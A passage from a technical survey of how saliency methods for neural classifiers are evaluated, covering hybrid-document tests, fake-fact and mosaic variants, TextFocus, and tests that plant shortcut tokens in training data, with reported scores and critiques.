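The likely cause is the softmax, the formula that turns raw scores into probabilities. With two classes, the probability of "positive" depends only on the difference s(positive) − s(negative). If "superb" lowers s(negative) by 3 and leaves s(positive) alone, the prediction is the same as if it had raised s(positive) by 3. Training does little to favor one arrangement over the other. But a method that explains only s(positive) would give "superb" a score of zero if the word only lowered s(negative).

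For gradient times input, one can show exactly what explaining the probability does. If p is the probability of "positive", then

∂p/∂eₜ = p(1 − p) · ∂[s(positive) − s(negative)]/∂eₜ

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every word in the document, so it doesn't affect which word ranks first. Explaining the probability therefore gives the same top word as explaining the difference between the two raw scores, which determines the prediction.

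The probability may have done worse on the newsgroups because, with twenty classes, it depends on evidence against every rival topic. A word can then score highly because it is evidence against the strongest rival, even if it comes from a sentence about a third topic.

Poerner and colleagues think the softmax also explains why LRP and DeepLIFT did comparatively badly on the QGRU, QLSTM and CNN for Yelp, since both methods work from the raw score. They planned to give the network a single output for the two classes, so that evidence for one would count against the other.

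LIMSSE's results only partly support this explanation. On the Yelp CNN, LIMSSE improved from .91 to .94 when it explained the probability instead of the raw score, as expected. On the QLSTM, however, it scored .93 with the raw score and .86 with the probability. If the QLSTM's raw score left out much of the evidence, LIMSSE should have scored poorly with it too, so the softmax probably isn't the only reason LRP scored .84 there. Explaining the probability may also make it harder for LIMSSE to rank words by relevance. If "good" and "superb" each push the probability of a short substring close to 1, the linear model has little basis for distinguishing them, while the raw score can still be much higher for "superb".

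### Evidence wider than the window

Occlusion scored .61 on the Yelp CNN, below the baseline of .66, and masking three words at a time lowered the score slightly, to .59. Poerner and colleagues attribute these results to redundant evidence outside the masked window.

They take this from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which illustrates it with a tiny network that adds two inputs and caps the sum at 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both a score of zero. The gradient is also zero. DeepLIFT compares the output with the output when both inputs are 0, and gives each input half the credit.

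Ribeiro and colleagues saw a similar effect on classifiers for which they knew which words mattered. They trained decision trees that used at most ten words per review and checked how many of those words each method recovered. A method that removed words one at a time did poorly, because removing a single word often had no effect on the prediction. LIME, which removes many words at once, recovered over 90% of the words.

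Redundancy should be especially troublesome on the CNN. Each filter keeps only its largest response, so if one "superb" disappears, the next-best phrase in the ten sentences can supply almost the same value. Wider windows help when they cover all the duplicates, but the duplicates in a hybrid are often in different sentences. The results with wider windows were accordingly mixed:

| Words masked at once | Yelp LSTM | Yelp QGRU | Yelp CNN |
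| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | .74 | .71 | .61 |
| 3 | .93 | .61 | .59 |
| 7 | .93 | .77 | .70 |
| Random baseline | .70 | .67 | .66 |

Redundancy can explain why occlusion stops finding evidence, but it should only bring occlusion down to chance. Results five to seven points below chance are too large a shortfall to come from which hybrids happened to be in the test. The two-class problem may contribute, since occlusion was used to explain the raw score, and gradient methods gained most on the CNN from switching to the probability. This is a guess, and the below-chance results remain partly unexplained.

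Occlusion did much better in the deletion test in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, where it was among the best methods at finding words both for and against a class. But deletion tests favour methods like occlusion, and the texts were single sentences, which have less room for duplicate evidence than ten-sentence hybrids.

### Does the test suit LIMSSE?

Some of LIMSSE's lead may come from how closely its design matches that of the test. This is an inference from how the two work, and the 2018 experiment did not examine it. If sentences average fifteen words, only about one substring in six crosses a sentence boundary, so LIMSSE mostly measures how the classifier reacts to pieces of single sentences. The test then checks which sentence the top word came from. Redundancy also does not affect LIMSSE, because "superb" gets full credit in its own substring even if "excellent" occurs three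 sentences later.

LIMSSE's mistakes may also lower its score less than those of other methods. A word next to "superb" appears in many of the same substrings, so if the linear model credits the wrong word, that word is most likely a neighbour, which usually still counts as a hit.

However, a good match between method and test is not necessarily unfair. If a classifier decides by adding up short cues, a method that measures short cues should explain it well. LIMSSE was also the best or joint best method on all five classifiers for the human-annotated newsgroup posts, which are not spliced. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019), the original LIME was the best of the methods tested on CNNs at picking out evidence specific to the predicted class. LIME does not use short substrings, so at least part of LIMSSE's success probably comes from its general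 approach of fitting a linear model to many altered texts.

LIMSSE's advantage depends on the evidence being short. It did badly on subject-verb agreement, where the relevant noun can be far from the verb. Poerner and colleagues expected this, since LIMSSE cannot detect a relation wider than its substrings. Varying the length of the substrings could separate the quality of the method from its fit to the test. If LIMSSE's accuracy on hybrids fell sharply once most substrings spanned two or three sentences, much of its lead would be due to that fit.

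## The same design with facts, sentences and images

Building a hybrid document requires only labelled pieces, a way to join them and a record of where each piece came from, so the design should work on other material. Researchers have applied it to question answering, photographs, single sentences and transformer language models. In each case some saliency methods scored far above chance and others did not, but the methods that did well often differed from test to test.

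### Fake facts in question answering

*Interpretable Question Answering on Knowledge Bases and Text* (Sydorova, Poerner and Roth, 2019) was the first extension, and its team included two of the original designers. The paper studies a network that fills in the blank in a sentence, such as the name of the character Walt Disney originally voiced. It answers using facts that share an entity (a named person, place or thing) with the question. Some facts are database entries and others are sentences from web pages. The saliency methods score whole facts instead of words.

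To test them, Sydorova and her co-authors mixed the real facts with fake ones:

1. Take a question and its real facts.
2. Pick another question at random with the same number of entities, and take its facts.
3. Replace the entities in those facts with entities from the first question. The results are the fake facts.
4. Run the network on the first question with the fake facts alone. If it still gives the correct answer, go back to step 2.
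5. Run the network on the real and fake facts together, and drop the question if the answer is wrong.
6. Count a hit if the saliency method gives its highest score to a real fact.

For example, one question was about the actor who played Patrick Bateman, a Wall Street serial killer. In a sentence about Herod dividing Judea into four kingdoms, "Wall Street" replaced "Judea". Without the replacement, the fake facts would not mention anything in the question.

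The 2018 test has no counterpart to step 4. In a hybrid document, a sentence from a negative review may contain enough praise to produce a "positive" prediction by itself. Here the fake facts can't produce the answer by themselves, so at least one real fact must have contributed. A fake fact could still have helped by adding to the evidence from the real facts.

The network answered 2,661 of the 9,309 test questions correctly with the mixed facts. The chance-corrected scores below are calculated from the hit counts.

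| Method | Pointing accuracy | Chance-corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input perturbation | .97 | .92 |
| LIME | .85 | .68 |
| Attention, last step | .80 | .55 |
| Attention, average of three steps | .78 | .52 |
| Attention, first step | .69 | .33 |
| Random baseline | .55 | 0 |

Input perturbation, a form of omission, removes one fact at a time and measures the fall in the answer's raw score as a share of the original score. The network computes attention weights, which represent how strongly it draws on each fact, three times per question. Every difference between adjacent entries in the table is statistically significant except the one between the last step and the average (p = 0.06).

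Input perturbation's success is surprising, because masking one word at a time did badly on many of the 2018 classifiers. Redundancy may be less of a problem here if a question often has only one fact that supplies the answer. The screening in step 4 may also help, because it selects questions on which removing the real facts changes the answer. LIME had a disadvantage that has little to do with its general approach, because it fitted its linear model to 1,000 random subsets of the facts, and a question can have as many as 5,500 facts. When there are more weights than samples, a least-squares fit has no unique solution. Sydorova and her co-authors also suspect that 1,000 samples were too few for the largest sets of facts.

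They then tested the ranking with people. They trained a second, weaker network, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 23, compared with 40 for the first. For questions that both networks answered the same way, 25 computer scientists and IT professionals saw the five top-scored facts for each network, without knowing which network each list came from. The participants rated which list explained the answer better, on a five-point scale from "definitely left" to "definitely right". If a saliency method is good, they should prefer the better network's list. The test had 600 tasks, 200 for each method.

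| | Attention (average) | LIME | Input perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred the better network | 19.5% | 23.5% | 16.5% |
| Difficult to say | 31.0% | 47.5% | 73.0% |
| Preferred the weaker network | 49.5% | 29.0% | 10.5% |
| Overall score (0 to 1) | .386 | .476 | .524 |

The overall score counts a definite vote for the better network as 1, a definite vote for the weaker one as 0, and "difficult to say" as 0.5. It ranks the three methods in the same order as the fake-facts test, and Sydorova and her co-authors take this agreement as support for the test.

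The support is weak. The difference between LIME and input perturbation was not significant (p = 0.07), and input perturbation produced identical lists for the two networks in 120 of its 200 tasks. A useless method that always showed identical lists would score about .5, which is also better than LIME and attention. Two unrelated rankings of three methods would agree one time in six by chance. The study does give some reason to distrust attention, because its lists led people towards the weaker network.

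### Mosaics of photographs

Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, used photographs. They arranged four of them in a two-by-two grid, which they call a mosaic. Two come from a target class and two from other classes, in random positions, and none was in the training data. The saliency method explains the target class, and its score is the share of positive relevance on the right photographs:

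Focus = (positive relevance on the two target images) / (positive relevance on the whole mosaic)

The two target images cover half of the mosaic, so a method that scattered its relevance at random would get about .5.

They first checked that the score depends on the network and not only on the pictures, because a saliency method can produce a convincing heat map by tracing the outlines of objects, whatever the network has learned. They used Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from a network's last convolutional layer. Its mean Focus was .94 on a network trained to tell cats from dogs, and .49 when the network had random weights. In a further experiment with three network designs, randomising only the top layer lowered the mean to about .5.

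Arias-Duart and her co-authors then compared six methods on twelve combinations of network and image collection. Grad-CAM's mean scores ran from .79 to .97 and LRP's from .60 to .97. Integrated gradients scored .50 to .69. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored .50 to .58.

A low score can come from a flaw in either the saliency method or the network, and someone has to look at the pictures to decide which. In one mosaic of peacocks and iguanas, part of the relevance for "peacock" fell on the round patch on an iguana's jowl, which resembles the eyespots on a peacock's feathers. In another mosaic, the network seemed to have trouble finding evidence for "classroom" in a picture of a classroom without tables. Arias-Duart and her co-authors call these shared bias and missing bias, and suggest using low-scoring mosaics to find out what a network has wrongly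 learned.

The choice of classes matters for the same reason. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) built one set of mosaics from tabby cats and sports cars and another from two similar breeds of mountain dog. Focus scores were much lower for the dogs, since much of the evidence for one breed is also evidence for the other. The researchers also measured whether different mosaics ranked the methods in the same order, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the cats and cars, agreement was .88 for the network ResNet50. For the smaller VGG11, it stayed below .6 on every set of mosaics. Ranking the methods therefore requires many mosaics, and the ranking may not hold for another network.

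*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) deals with shared bias by changing the network. Fresz and colleagues describe this variant as giving each image in the mosaic a separate output section that receives information from that image alone. The other images cannot affect that output, so any relevance a saliency method assigns to them must be an error. That fact is a much firmer basis for scoring than a label, but the altered network differs from the one people use.

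### TextFocus

In *TextFocus*, Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024) adapted the mosaics to text. They write that no existing measure could assess faithfulness in language tasks without relying on people, and they group the 2018 work with pointing games based on human annotation. That is true of the small newsgroup benchmark, which uses lists of relevant words, but hybrid documents need no such annotation. *TextFocus* is better understood as a revision of the hybrid-document test, with three main changes.

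Half of the sentences in each mosaic come from a target class, and the saliency method always explains that class. This fixes the chance level at about .5, so there is no need to measure a baseline for each classifier. But the classifier may not have chosen the target class for the mosaic as a whole, and then the method explains a decision the classifier did not make.

Mariotti and his co-authors also use only texts that the classifier labels correctly when each is presented alone. Each text has its own label, whereas in the 2018 test a sentence took the label of a longer document. These two conditions make it more likely that a text labelled "positive" contains something the classifier treats as positive.

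The last change is that every word counts towards the score, not just the top one. The calculation uses four sums, which Arias-Duart, Mariotti and colleagues (2023), in *A Confusion Matrix for Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, borrowed from the evaluation of classifiers:

- TP: positive scores in target-class sentences
- TN: negative scores in the other sentences
- FP: positive scores in the other sentences
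- FN: negative scores in target-class sentences

The first two are in the right place and the last two in the wrong place. Before adding up, one divides each sentence's total by its number of words, so that long sentences do not dominate. Then

TextFocus = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

Take an invented mosaic of two sentences with "positive" as the target class:

| Sentence | Label | Scores for "positive" | Positive total ÷ length | Negative total ÷ length |
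| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A superb film | positive | a 0.0, superb 0.9, film −0.3 | 0.9/3 = .30 (TP) | 0.3/3 = .10 (FN) |
| The plot drags badly | negative | the 0.0, plot 0.2, drags −0.6, badly −0.6 | 0.2/4 = .05 (FP) | 1.2/4 = .30 (TN) |

The score is (.30 + .30) / (.30 + .30 + .05 + .10) = .80.

This calculation drops the minus signs from the negative totals. The published formulas keep them, which would make TN −.30 and FN −.10. The numerator would then be .30 − .30 = 0, and a mostly correct explanation would score 0. Mariotti and his co-authors must have meant absolute values, because in their published simulation with random word scores, the TextFocus scores formed a bell curve around .5 that narrowed as the sentences got longer. With the minus signs, the numerator and denominator would both vary around zero, and their ratio would be erratic at any sentence length.

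Counting every word uses information that the 2018 score ignores, but it also changes which methods score well. A method that always puts its top score in the right place but scatters small scores over the rest of the text would have a pointing accuracy of 1 and might have a TextFocus score not far above .5. Dividing by sentence length also gives each word less weight in a longer sentence. A score of 0.9 for "superb" adds .30 to the total in a three-word sentence but only .03 in a thirty-word one.

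Mariotti and his co-authors tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on three collections. SST-2 consists of sentences and phrases from film reviews, IMDB of whole film reviews, and Emotion of tweets labelled with one of six emotions. Mosaics had four texts for SST-2 and Emotion. For IMDB they had two, each shorter than 256 tokens, because DistilBERT accepts at most 512. The mean scores were:

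| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Emotion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | .918 | .830 | .943 |
| LIME | .902 | .852 | .845 |
| Gradient, gradient times input, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | about .5 | about .5 | about .5 |

Gradient SHAP averages gradients at random points between a baseline and a noisy copy of the text. Mariotti and his co-authors rate integrated gradients best overall, although LIME did slightly better on IMDB. LIME samples randomly, so its scores can change from one run to the next.

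Integrated gradients scored .51 on SST-2 with a randomly initialised network, compared with .91 with the trained one. When they built Emotion mosaics from tweets that the classifier had labelled wrongly, scores were lower and more variable but still fairly high. They also placed copies of one sentence side by side, and the words ranked in much the same order by score in each copy, which is some evidence that splicing does not greatly disturb the scores.

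They name two limitations, shared evidence and missing evidence, which also arise with the photographs. A mislabelled text, for example, may contain no evidence for its label.

### Why the rankings differ

Integrated gradients scored near chance on most of the photographs but had the best results on two of the three text collections. One likely reason is the number of steps used to approximate the integral, which was 30 in the photograph experiments. For TextFocus, Mariotti and her co-authors kept adding steps until the word scores added up to the change in the network's output, with an error below 1%. The 2018 experiment, where integrated gradients with 50 steps did poorly on the newsgroup LSTM, did not include this completeness check.

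The unit of scoring probably matters as well. Fresz and colleagues observed that integrated-gradients maps of photographs look mostly like noise that is somewhat stronger on the relevant parts. Adding up every positive pixel therefore includes all the noise. In text, a method first combines the hundreds of numbers in an embedding into one score per word, so much of the noise may cancel out.

DeepLIFT fell from among the best methods in 2018 to chance level on DistilBERT. The 2018 version used LRP's rule for gates, which multiply signals together in recurrent networks. Transformers also multiply signals, in their attention layers, and a version without a suitable rule for this could easily go wrong. The DistilBERT result is therefore a reason to distrust the implementation tested there on transformers, but it is weak evidence about DeepLIFT on the older networks. LIME and its relatives have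 been more consistent, scoring high on hybrid documents, fake facts and text mosaics.

### Recent tests on transformers and language models

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, call their Sequence Pointing Game a "standardized version of hybrid document evaluation". They take segments of equal length from texts of different classes that the classifier labelled correctly and with the highest confidence, and join them in random order. For each class, they calculate the share of positive relevance that falls on the matching segment, then average the shares. They use the test to support the B-cos model, a modified BERT whose whole computation on a given text reduces to one weighted sum of the word embeddings. The weights provide the explanation, so the model needs no separate saliency method.

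| Method | AG News (topics) | IMDB (sentiment) | HateXplain (hate speech) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B-cos explanation, B-cos BERT | .88 | .70 | .78 |
| Shapley value sampling, ordinary BERT | .83 | .71 | .67 |
| DecompX, ordinary BERT | .84 | .63 | .67 |
| LIME, ordinary BERT | .80 | .60 | .58 |
| Sequential integrated gradients, ordinary BERT | .65 | .59 | .66 |
| Attention, ordinary BERT | .50 | .50 | .50 |
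| Gradient times input, ordinary BERT | .45 | .49 | .47 |

Shapley value sampling estimates a word's average effect as words are added in random orders, and DecompX tracks each word's contribution through the layers of a transformer. Attention scores exactly .50 because its weights are the same whichever class is being explained. If 70% of the attention falls on the first of two segments, its share is .70 for one class and .30 for the other, and any such pair averages .50. A method that gives the same weights for every class therefore gets no credit under this design.

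The B-cos explanations scored highest on two collections and slightly below Shapley value sampling on IMDB. The networks differed as well as the explanations, so part of the advantage may come from B-cos BERT relying on evidence that is easier to locate. LIME scored .60 on IMDB, far below its .85 on the same collection in TextFocus. The networks, LIME settings and scoring rules all differed, so scores from different versions of the test can't be compared.

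For language models that generate text, tests check whether attribution falls on the part of the input that the model needed. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports a test that loosely resembles the hybrid-document test but uses system prompts, the standing instructions that a chat model receives before the user's message. In every case tested, a paragraph of the prompt received a larger share of the attribution when the question concerned that paragraph than when the question was neutral. This is a lenient standard, since a share can rise and still be small.

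*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* ran its test on four language models, using 2,000 inputs that each joined a story passage to a science passage. Integrated gradients scored between −0.28 and −0.41, meaning it put more attribution on the irrelevant story than on the marked evidence. The paper's proposed method, HETA, scored between 4.25 and 5.10. These figures are hard to interpret because the scoring formula as stated cannot give a result above 1. The science passage also always came second, directly before the question, so a method that favoured recent text would have had an advantage.

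*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) avoids the problem of a fixed order. It gives a model two passages and groups the cases by whether the model answered from the first or the second. In both groups, a good method should rank words from the passage the model used above words from the other. A method called MechLight did so consistently. The results also showed a positional bias, which may come from the models or from the attribution methods. If the evidence had always been in the same place, that bias could have looked like a faithful explanation.

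## The rival view: test only on evidence planted in training

The source labels in a hybrid document show where evidence for a class is likely to be, but not which words the classifier used. Some researchers argue that testers can only know what the classifier used if they plant the evidence themselves. These researchers add an artificial cue to the training data, confirm that the classifier relies on it, and check whether a saliency method finds it. Sarpong and Commey consider this approach important because it provides a controlled ground truth for what the classifier relies on, which human annotations alone cannot.

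Bastings and colleagues designed the main version for text, intending it for developers looking for shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training data but fail elsewhere. Film-review classifiers, for example, learn to rely on phrases such as "7 / 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review. Measuring accuracy on ordinary test reviews won't reveal this, because those reviews contain the same phrases. Bastings and colleagues count the 2018 experiment among the studies that rely on strong assumptions about the right answer.

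Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, make the same case for images, tables and time series. They argue that many widely used measures are unreliable because they have no external reference. With synthetic data, they can remove one component without damaging the rest. They treat the resulting change in the model's output as that component's true importance, which favours omission, as deletion tests do.

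### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and her co-authors used three two-class collections: the film reviews of SST-2 (20 tokens on average) and IMDB (about ten times as long), and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not toxic. Their protocol works like this:

1. Choose a rule based on invented tokens that occur nowhere in the original texts.
2. Copy some real training examples, insert the tokens at random positions, and label each copy by the rule, whatever the text says. The copies make the collection 20% larger.
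3. Train one classifier on the mixture and another of the same design on the original data alone.
4. Run both on a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
5. Run the saliency methods on the classifier trained on the mixture, and check how highly they rank the planted tokens.

There are three kinds of rule. In this table, ZERO, ONE and CONTEXT stand for the invented tokens.

| Shortcut | Planted in each text | Rule |
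| --- | --- | --- |
| Single token | ZERO or ONE | The token sets the label |
| Token in context | CONTEXT, and ZERO or ONE | ZERO or ONE sets the label, but only if CONTEXT is also present |
| Ordered pair | ZERO and ONE | Whichever comes first sets the label |

The two-token rules imitate real shortcuts such as "3 out of 10", which is much more informative about a review than "3" alone. To discourage classifiers from relying on one token of a pair, Bastings and her co-authors also inserted single tokens into some of the original examples without changing the labels.

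The classifiers trained on the mixtures scored at least 99.7% on the planted test sets, and those trained on the original data scored 50%. The 50% is expected because the planted label is random and the rest of the text gives no information about it. A classifier can therefore reach 100% only by using the planted tokens. Accuracy on the unmodified test sets fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so the classifiers trained on the mixtures had learned the ordinary task too.

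This is a much stronger guarantee than a source label, but it is less complete for the two-token rules. Every text in the token-in-context test set contains CONTEXT, so a classifier that ignored CONTEXT and followed ZERO or ONE would also score 100%. The single tokens in the training data make this unlikely, and running the classifier on texts that contain only one of the two tokens would test it.

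### Precision at k

The main score is the share of planted tokens that a method puts at the top of its ranking:

precision@k = (1/|D|) · Σₓ |topₖ(x) ∩ planted(x)| / k

Here D is the set of planted test texts, k is the number of planted tokens in each text (one or two), and topₖ(x) is the set of the k highest-scored tokens in text x. If a text contains ZERO and ONE and a method's top two tokens are ZERO and "dull", it scores 0.5 on that text. Choosing tokens at random scored between 0.00 and 0.10. Bastings and her co-authors also report the mean rank, which is how far down the ranking you must go, on average, to find all the planted tokens.

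The tables show the best-known versions of each method. Integrated gradients explains the raw score, and its baseline is the mask token for BERT and zeros for the LSTM. LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each input.

| BERT | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2, single token | .99 | .29 | .71 | .98 |
| SST-2, token in context | .99 | .58 | .58 | .88 |
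| SST-2, ordered pair | 1.00 | .31 | .71 | .77 |
| IMDB, single token | .99 | .59 | .99 | .99 |
| IMDB, token in context | .87 | .35 | .62 | .77 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | .96 | .50 | .61 | .71 |
| Toxicity, single token | .99 | .41 | .69 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity, token in context | .99 | .43 | .50 | .59 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 1.00 | .47 | .47 | .78 |

| LSTM | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | LIME |
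| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2, single token | .95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST-2, token in context | .50 | .76 | .72 | .84 |
| SST-2, ordered pair | .51 | .92 | .83 | .85 |
| IMDB, single token | 1.00 | 1.00 | .99 | 1.00 |
| IMDB, token in context | .50 | .35 | .67 | .66 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | .52 | .81 | .80 | .80 |
| Toxicity, single token | .37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity, token in context | .54 | .68 | .95 | .85 |
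| Toxicity, ordered pair | .56 | .88 | .95 | .66 |

On BERT, the gradient norm scored .99 or more in seven of the nine settings. On the LSTM, it scored about .5 in six of the nine, all with two-token shortcuts. A method that always found one of the two tokens and missed the other would score .5 in those settings. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

Gradient times input fell from 1.00 to .35 on the LSTM when the IMDB shortcut changed from a single token to a token in context. Its mean rank was 212, worse than the 161 for random choice. The random ranks imply texts of roughly 240 tokens, so one of the planted tokens must usually have been near the bottom of the ranking, where a signed method puts strong evidence against a class. But CONTEXT doesn't favour either class by itself, so it is unclear what sign its score should have. Precision at k counts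 the low rank as a miss, although the token's score may reflect its importance.

A method's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. On BERT with the single-token IMDB shortcut, integrated gradients scored .99 with the mask token as baseline, .59 with zeros and .28 with the padding token. Averaging the slopes instead of taking their norm lowered the plain gradient's precision on BERT to between .34 and .46.

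### Why gradient times input fails on BERT

Gradient times input scored at most .59 on BERT, probably because BERT rescales each token's embedding to a standard size before using it. Stretching an embedding then doesn't change the output, so the slope in the embedding's direction is close to zero. Gradient times input measures only that slope, multiplied by the embedding's length. The gradient norm combines the slopes in all directions, so it keeps information that gradient times input loses.

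This is an inference from BERT's design, and it assumes that the methods scored the embeddings before the rescaling. It would also explain why integrated gradients with a zero baseline had exactly the same precision as gradient times input in all nine BERT settings, with either 100 or 1,000 steps. The path from zero to the text only stretches the embeddings, so the extra steps add nothing. The inference also fits the near-chance scores of gradient times input on BERT models in the later versions of the hybrid test.

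Bastings and her co-authors suggest a different reason why the norm works better on BERT than on the LSTM. BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input past that layer unchanged, may make its gradients less noisy.

### Comparing the gradient norm's two results

The gradient norm was among the worst methods on hybrid documents, but it was the best one for finding planted shortcuts in BERT. The two experiments differ in several ways:

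| | Hybrid documents (2018) | Planted shortcuts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifiers | Recurrent, quasi-recurrent and convolutional | BERT and a bidirectional LSTM |
| Evidence | Many words, often for competing classes | One or two tokens that settle the label |
| Success | Top word comes from a text with the predicted label | Top words are the planted tokens |
| Random choice | .19 to .70 | .00 to .10 |
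| Sign of the score | Needed to tell evidence for the class from evidence against it | Rarely needed |

The 2018 experiment did not include BERT, so the norm's high scores on BERT don't contradict its results. On the LSTM, which allows a closer comparison, the norm scored near chance on hybrid documents for both corpora, but .95 and 1.00 on single tokens planted in film reviews. The type of classifier therefore can't fully explain the difference.

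The norm's lack of a sign, which hurt it on hybrid Yelp reviews, probably explains much of the rest, because no words for the other class seriously compete with a planted token. Bastings and her co-authors also got very similar results on test sets in which the shortcut always contradicted the original label. The trained classifiers had learned to follow the token regardless of the review's content, so words for the other class had little influence.

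The norm therefore seems good at finding the tokens BERT is most sensitive to, but unable to show which class they support. A developer looking for shortcuts mainly needs to find those tokens. Bastings and her co-authors advise preferring the norm on BERT when a simple token combination could determine the label, which is reasonable for that purpose. Someone who wants to know why a mixed review was classified as positive should use a signed method. LIME is a safer choice when the purpose is unclear, since it or its variants did fairly well in both kinds of test.

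A high score on planted shortcuts also does not show what a method highlights when there is no shortcut. Kamp and colleagues tested this with their random-label data. On BERT, the plain gradient's top-ranked tokens were less evenly spread across positions than any other method's on all three artificial datasets. Their distance from an even spread was .39 to .53 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with .11 to .37 for the other five methods. A developer who sees this method highlight a word strongly should therefore confirm the shortcut in another way, for example by changing the word and rerunning the classifier.

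### Data Staining

An earlier version of the idea changes the labels but not the texts. Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020), in *Data Staining*, picked two words at random and found all the training texts that contained both. They gave all of these texts the label that had been less common among them. They tested saliency methods only if the trained classifier gave that label to at least 90% of such texts. For each method, they counted how many of the two words it ranked among its top one to five words.

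On most of the black-box classifiers, the best method was a simple greedy one that repeatedly removes the word whose removal changes the output most. It generally beat LIME and SHAP, a related method based on Shapley values. The classifiers all treated a text as an unordered collection of words, so this ranking of methods may not hold for an LSTM or BERT.

Because the words are real, the test texts look like ordinary ones. But real words occur together. If one of the chosen words nearly always appears with a third word, the classifier may learn the third word instead, and the test will penalise a method that correctly highlights it. Sippy and her co-authors repeated the procedure with five random choices of words and argued that such errors affect all methods equally on average. Poerner and her co-authors needed a similar assumption for misleading source labels. Invented tokens avoid the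 problem because their positions and labels are random with respect to the rest of the text.

### Are planted cues like ordinary evidence?

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, call planted shortcuts the most valid of the earlier approaches they review, but object that a model's behavior and explanations may differ greatly between texts with a planted cue and texts without one. The test would then show only whether a method detects known shortcuts. They prefer to remove the top-scored words and retrain the model.

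A later experiment gives this objection some support. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in short excerpts from IMDB reviews and trained the 2019 language model GPT-2 to classify them. One name appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. With these names in 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy on positive test reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% with the "negative" actor's name.

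They traced the effect to a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. These heads moved the prediction towards a label based on the name alone. Disabling them cut the average accuracy loss caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6, but changed accuracy on reviews with their original names by less than one point. GPT-2 therefore seems to process the planted names largely through components that have little effect on its accuracy on ordinary reviews. A saliency method could explain those components accurately but the rest of the model poorly.

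The objection matters less for debugging. Models may process real shortcuts the same way as planted ones, and Bastings and her co-authors recommend methods only for finding shortcuts. It matters more if someone uses their table to choose a method for explaining ordinary sentiment predictions, where the evidence is spread over many words.

### Recent versions

Eshuijs and her co-authors also used the names they planted to test saliency methods. They checked how well each method's scores, ignoring their sign, separated planted names from random ones. LIME and their own method, which scores words by what the influential attention heads take from them, both did better than integrated gradients. They did not test the gradient norm, so its success on BERT remains unconfirmed for GPT-2. No one seems to have repeated the full 2021 protocol on a current large language model.

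*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) varied the strength of the planted cue. On 100 Yelp test reviews, the SHAP scores of the planted words shrank as the link between word and label in the training data weakened. This is a useful addition to tests in which the cue always determines the label, because it shows that the scores can track differences in the cue's strength.

Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used ordinary words as the cue in *GECOBench*. They wrote female, male and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences, such as "She loves to spend time with her favorite cat", and trained BERT to tell the versions apart. Only the gendered words differ, so nothing else is evidence for the label. Integrated gradients did best on all the BERT models, unlike in the 2021 results. The scoring may explain part of the difference, since it measures the share of all attribution that falls on the gendered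 words. A method that gives every word a positive score, as the gradient norm does, loses points even if it ranks the right words first. *GECOBench* also defines correctness by association with the label rather than by what the model used. If BERT relied on a stereotype it had learned earlier, a method that faithfully reported this would lose points too.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, changed the inputs instead of the training data, and scored internal features of a language model instead of words. Attribution located the effect of an inserted sentiment cue fairly well, at .792 on a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored .520 when they deleted a cue, a weakness that a test using only added cues would not have revealed.

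Researchers may also be able to get a known answer without planting anything. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) search a training set for patterns that go with a label, such as "never" with contradiction in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. This association alone does not show that a classifier relies on the pattern, so they edit the pattern out of real examples while keeping the meaning. If the classifier's probability for that label falls, the classifier was using the pattern. Of the ten patterns they tested, BERT used nine and RoBERTa, a closely related model, used six. They did not test saliency methods, but verified patterns could serve as natural shortcuts for such a test and would avoid much of Madsen and her co-authors' objection. The evidence would be weaker than with planted tokens in one respect, because an average effect over many examples does not show that the pattern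 was the most important part of any particular text.

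## Does the source document show what the classifier used, and for which tasks?

Testers know the right answer for a planted token because they put it there. For hybrid documents, Poerner and colleagues instead assume that, on average, the strongest evidence for a class lies in text from documents of that class. A few exceptions do not refute a claim about averages, but it matters how common they are and for which tasks the claim is true at all.

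### Exceptions to the assumption

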